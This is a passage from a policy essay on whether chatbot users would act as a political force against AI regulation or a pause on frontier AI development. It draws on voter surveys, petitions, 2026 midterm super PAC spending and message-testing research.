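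There is no comparable result yet from the American laws. New York's takes effect in January. Researchers could survey daily chatbot users there and in a state without age checks, before the law starts and again a few months later, about their support for age checks and for a pause in frontier AI development. If New Yorkers' support for age checks fell but their support for a pause didn't, they would be distinguishing between rules that affect their own chatbot and rules that don't. If support for both fell, even a minor inconvenience might turn users against other kinds of AI regulation.

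## Whether chatbot users act as a political force

Chatbot users have not organised any opposition to AI rules as large as the British petition against age checks, and apparently none to limits on frontier models. They may not care enough to act, or they may not have had a reason to.

### How a small group can defeat a large one

Salience is how much an issue affects how people vote or act, which can differ greatly from the opinions they give pollsters. In April 2013, roughly nine in ten Americans, including most gun owners, supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a bill to extend the checks fell six votes short in the Senate. The usual explanation is that many opponents would vote against a senator over guns, while few supporters would.

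Suppose 300,000 people vote in a hypothetical House district, of whom 180,000 support a pause on training and 30,000 oppose it because they fear for their chatbots. If 2% of the supporters and 25% of these opponents would change their vote over the issue, a candidate who backs the pause gains 3,600 votes and loses 7,500. Although supporters outnumber these opponents six to one, the candidate loses votes overall unless more than about 4% of supporters would change their vote over the pause.

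*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites research that elites and institutions influence policy more than the public does when few people rank an issue highly. Brad Carson, who helps lead a political group that wants stronger AI rules, conceded to NBC News that "AI isn't the first thing on every voter's mind". By October 2026, about a fifth of Americans put AI among their top five issues, though some of them may want less regulation.

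Strong feelings about AI are mostly negative. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) reports an April survey of 2,840 registered voters, who were almost evenly split on whether AI would improve their daily lives. But 23% strongly disagreed, and only 10% strongly agreed. Likewise, 23% thought AI's harms significantly outweighed its benefits, and 10% thought the reverse. If strong feelings lead people to act, AI's critics start with an advantage of more than two to one.

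### The people who vote

Verasight used commercial voter files, rather than people's memories, to check who had voted in 2024. Of all respondents, 57% wanted the government to regulate AI significantly, 34% wanted some regulation and 9% wanted very little. Support for significant regulation was 50% among registered people who had not voted in the 2024 general election, 59% among those who had, and 71% among those who had voted in a primary.

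Primary voters seem to account for most of the gap. They made up about a third of the sample, judging by how their answers to another question combine with everyone else's. For overall support to be 57%, support among the rest must have been about 50%, the same as among people who skipped the general election. The estimate is rough, but it matters because many members of Congress hold safe seats and are more likely to lose a primary than a general election.

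Verasight did not publish answers by chatbot use or adjust the comparison for age. Older people vote more often and are warier of AI, which could explain part of the gap. This age difference in turnout would also weaken chatbot users as a bloc, since young adults use chatbots most and are the least likely to vote. Respondents were also less keen on putting the government in charge, with only 28% saying it should be mainly responsible for AI safety and 43% choosing the companies.

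### What users have organised

The clearest attempt by users to lobby legislators is a Change.org petition, *Stop SB 243 & EU AI Act* (Jessica R, 2026), which had 629 signatures in May 2026. It asked California's legislature, the European Parliament and Congress to amend or abolish the two laws so that adults could keep emotionally warm chatbots. The petition blamed the laws for the retirement of GPT-4o, though OpenAI had given low use as a reason. It also objected to reminders every three hours, which California requires only for minors.

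Jessica R lost a chatbot, blamed regulation and appealed to politicians, as the argument from dependence predicts. Her mistakes matter too, because a company could retire a model for its own reasons during a pause and users might blame the pause. But she accepted strict safeguards for children and did not mention limits on AI training.

Other petitions have attracted even less support. Only 30 people had signed *Oppose the Extremes & choose regulation over outright ban of Human-like A.I*, which defended users of Character.AI and Replika and, as its title suggests, favoured some regulation. The 17 people who signed *We Deserve Connection* wanted OpenAI to offer verified adults a less restricted companion. The Keep4o campaign was far larger, but it mostly directed its demands at OpenAI.

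The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has an online form that helps people write to Congress against the GUARD Act's age checks. After legislators narrowed the bill to AI companions, EFF continued to oppose it, explaining that users would still have to prove who they were. Some people who fill in the form probably depend on chatbots. But EFF is not a users' association, and its objection would not apply to a pause on training, which would not require anyone to show identification.

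No association of chatbot users appears to be campaigning against limits on frontier AI, and no chatbot company is known to have used its product to ask people to contact politicians, as Uber did with its app. A small group or a brief trial of such a prompt could have gone unnoticed, but a campaign on Uber's scale would probably have made the news.

Stand With Crypto, a group backed by the exchange Coinbase, has tried since 2023 to mobilise cryptocurrency owners. Its main problem has been "proving that those voters exist", according to Punchbowl News' *On the hunt for the crypto faithful*. White (2026) noted in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that 82% of the candidates it endorsed in 2024 already had at least a 75% chance of winning. Their victories therefore don't show that crypto owners changed any results. Chatbot users may be harder still to organise, because crypto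 owners can all make money from a favourable law, while a student and a programmer who both use ChatGPT may want different things from the government.

### Business customers

Companies that depend on AI have more reason to lobby than individual users do. In the earlier example, a year without a chatbot cost one user $240, which hardly justifies a campaign. A company with 10,000 employees who each got that much value from AI would lose $2.4 million over the same year and could afford a lobbyist.

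Businesses also have trade associations that could lobby for them. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the coalition seeking changes to Adam's Law, could oppose a pause without recruiting anyone, but it is less clear that its members would want it to. A bank that uses AI to summarise documents might be content to keep its current model for a year, while a software company that competes on the quality of its AI tools might want a newer one sooner.

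### The super PACs of 2026

The biggest AI spending in the midterms came from super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, one of the two main networks, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. These donors have their own reasons to oppose strict rules, regardless of what chatbot users think.

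Public First, which Carson helps lead and Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. Both networks support some safeguards and want to protect children online, according to a CNBC report reposted by Rep. Lieu's office. Because they are not simply for and against regulation, their election results are only indirect evidence about public support for a pause.

White (2026) reported in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* that AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by election day. Of this, $50.2 million helped Democrats. The table shows some of these races.

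| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First spent about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future spent over $4 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) won |
| North Carolina's 1st District | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; the Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules, later spent $612,000 against her | Don Davis (D) won |
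| Colorado's 8th District | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) won |
| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Shomari Figures (D) won |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, spent on an advertisement promoting AI and supporting Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) won |

The New York primary was the most direct contest over AI policy, because Bores had co-written the state's RAISE Act. Public First backed Bores and outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, but he lost to Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept one supporter of AI rules out of Congress, but another won the primary.

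The spending may have been meant to influence other politicians. White told Michigan Public in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that a junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI policy, but that defeating one could discourage other candidates from supporting strict rules. In this case politicians had reason to fear wealthy donors, rather than angry users as in Culpepper and Thelen's account.

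The threat does not seem to have worked very well. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that after the June primaries, candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced" and the industry's money had made AI more visible to voters. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries but then largely stayed out of close general-election races, which accounted for only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending by late October. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". In October, according to Stan, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

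Still, the results are poor evidence of what voters think about AI. Democrats won all five general-election races in the table, whichever side of the AI dispute had spent money. They also won control of Congress that night, and most Republicans backed by either network lost. AI may explain some of the Democrats' success. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped them. Andrews, for instance, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

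Local votes on data centres are easier to interpret, because people voted directly on something AI companies need. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Many chatbot users must have been able to vote, but too few supported the data centres to save them. Many may never have connected a data centre near their town with the speed of ChatGPT.

### What the advertisements promised

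Most of the advertisements paid for with AI money did not discuss AI. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, had collected more than 175 of them by August. They covered state and federal races. In Texas, an advertisement from Leading the Future's Republican arm promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" who supported technology investment to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). It did not mention AI by name, and Gober won the nomination.

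When the industry promoted AI, it seldom mentioned the chatbots people use. Build American AI, Leading the Future's advocacy group, planned to spend millions defending data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Its message was that America should build what it needs to lead the world in AI while protecting families and communities, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The group did want ordinary people to take part, as its plan included "grassroots engagement". It was also reportedly paying influencers to warn that China's progress in AI threatened American jobs, data privacy and national security (IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*).

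The Kansas advertisement came closer to suggesting that regulation would take something away. It warned that politicians such as Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would regulate AI "for their benefit". An older advertisement from the American Edge Project, an industry group, featured a customer, the co-owner of a beverage company, who credited AI with making the business more efficient and then urged leaders to protect America's competitive edge. A chatbot user might recognise the claim about efficiency, but the appeal to leaders is again about the country's position in the world.

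Companies may have avoided the subject because no serious bill threatened chatbots, or because they expected the appeal to fail. Judging by Verasight's survey, about half the audience would have disagreed with an advertisement saying that AI improves daily life. A warning that Congress was about to switch off ChatGPT might do much better, but the industry has had no occasion to try it.

### Which warnings move people

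Campaigners for AI rules have tested their own messages more openly. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages picked at random, so each message appeared about 3,500 times. Having to choose stops people from rating every message highly.

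Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came third, with moderate results. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, which ranked last. The messages about children were the most consistent, and people without children ranked that theme second.

The danger that supporters of a pause most want to prevent was the least persuasive reason to act, and the more persuasive messages lead more naturally to retraining workers or child-safety rules than to limits on AI training. Even the messages about jobs may not produce much action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about work but seldom connected the risk to their own jobs with politics. Many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

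The test measured only which messages people preferred, not how many people would act on them. It also took place nine months before the July breach, which may have made warnings about losing control of AI more believable. Most of the researchers work for groups that campaign on AI, and they tested no message from the other side. Testing a seventh theme, such as "Congress wants to take away your chatbot", would show whether that threat moves people more than a threat to their jobs, especially if researchers compared daily users with everyone else.

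### Dormant users, or no bloc at all

People who expect users to become a political force can reasonably reply that this has not been tested. No American law has threatened to take away every chatbot, and the order against Fable 5 left customers with older models. The GPT-4o protests began within days and with no existing organisation, so users' silence now is weak evidence of how they would react to losing chatbots. Uber's riders were not a political group either until the company organised them.

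Some chatbot companies could not easily rally their users as Uber did. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to explain why their chief executives had called for slower AI development, while Meta or a company that serves open models might have less difficulty.

Chatbot users lack much of what holds a political bloc together. Many gun owners think of themselves as gun owners, meet others at ranges and shows, and belong to organisations that tell them how politicians have voted. Few people think of themselves as chatbot users in that way. The main exception is people attached to an AI companion or a particular model, who have built communities around it. They are a small minority, and their complaints have been about things other than training.

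Some enthusiastic users may even campaign against AI's risks. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and sorted them into 20 groups by their attitudes. They considered the "Tech-Positive Urbanites" one of the easiest groups to mobilise on AI's risks. People in this group use AI avidly, trust it more than most people do and are unusually likely to protest. The researchers were looking for potential supporters and had many groups to choose from, but the example shows that heavy use and activism against AI's risks can go together. Young people, the most frequent users, have also become angrier about AI. In a Gallup survey cited in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*, the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI rose from 22% to 31%, while the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%.

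For now, a lack of shared interest seems to explain chatbot users' silence on frontier AI better than dormancy does, since many users want more regulation and would keep their chatbots under most proposals. But it is less useful for predicting what they would do if a bill threatened the chatbots themselves. A serious vote in Congress on a pause would help test the two explanations. If users have only been dormant, legislators should hear from many people who rely on chatbots for ordinary work and study. If the complaints come mainly from trade associations and users of companion chatbots, most chatbot users probably don't see themselves as having a side.
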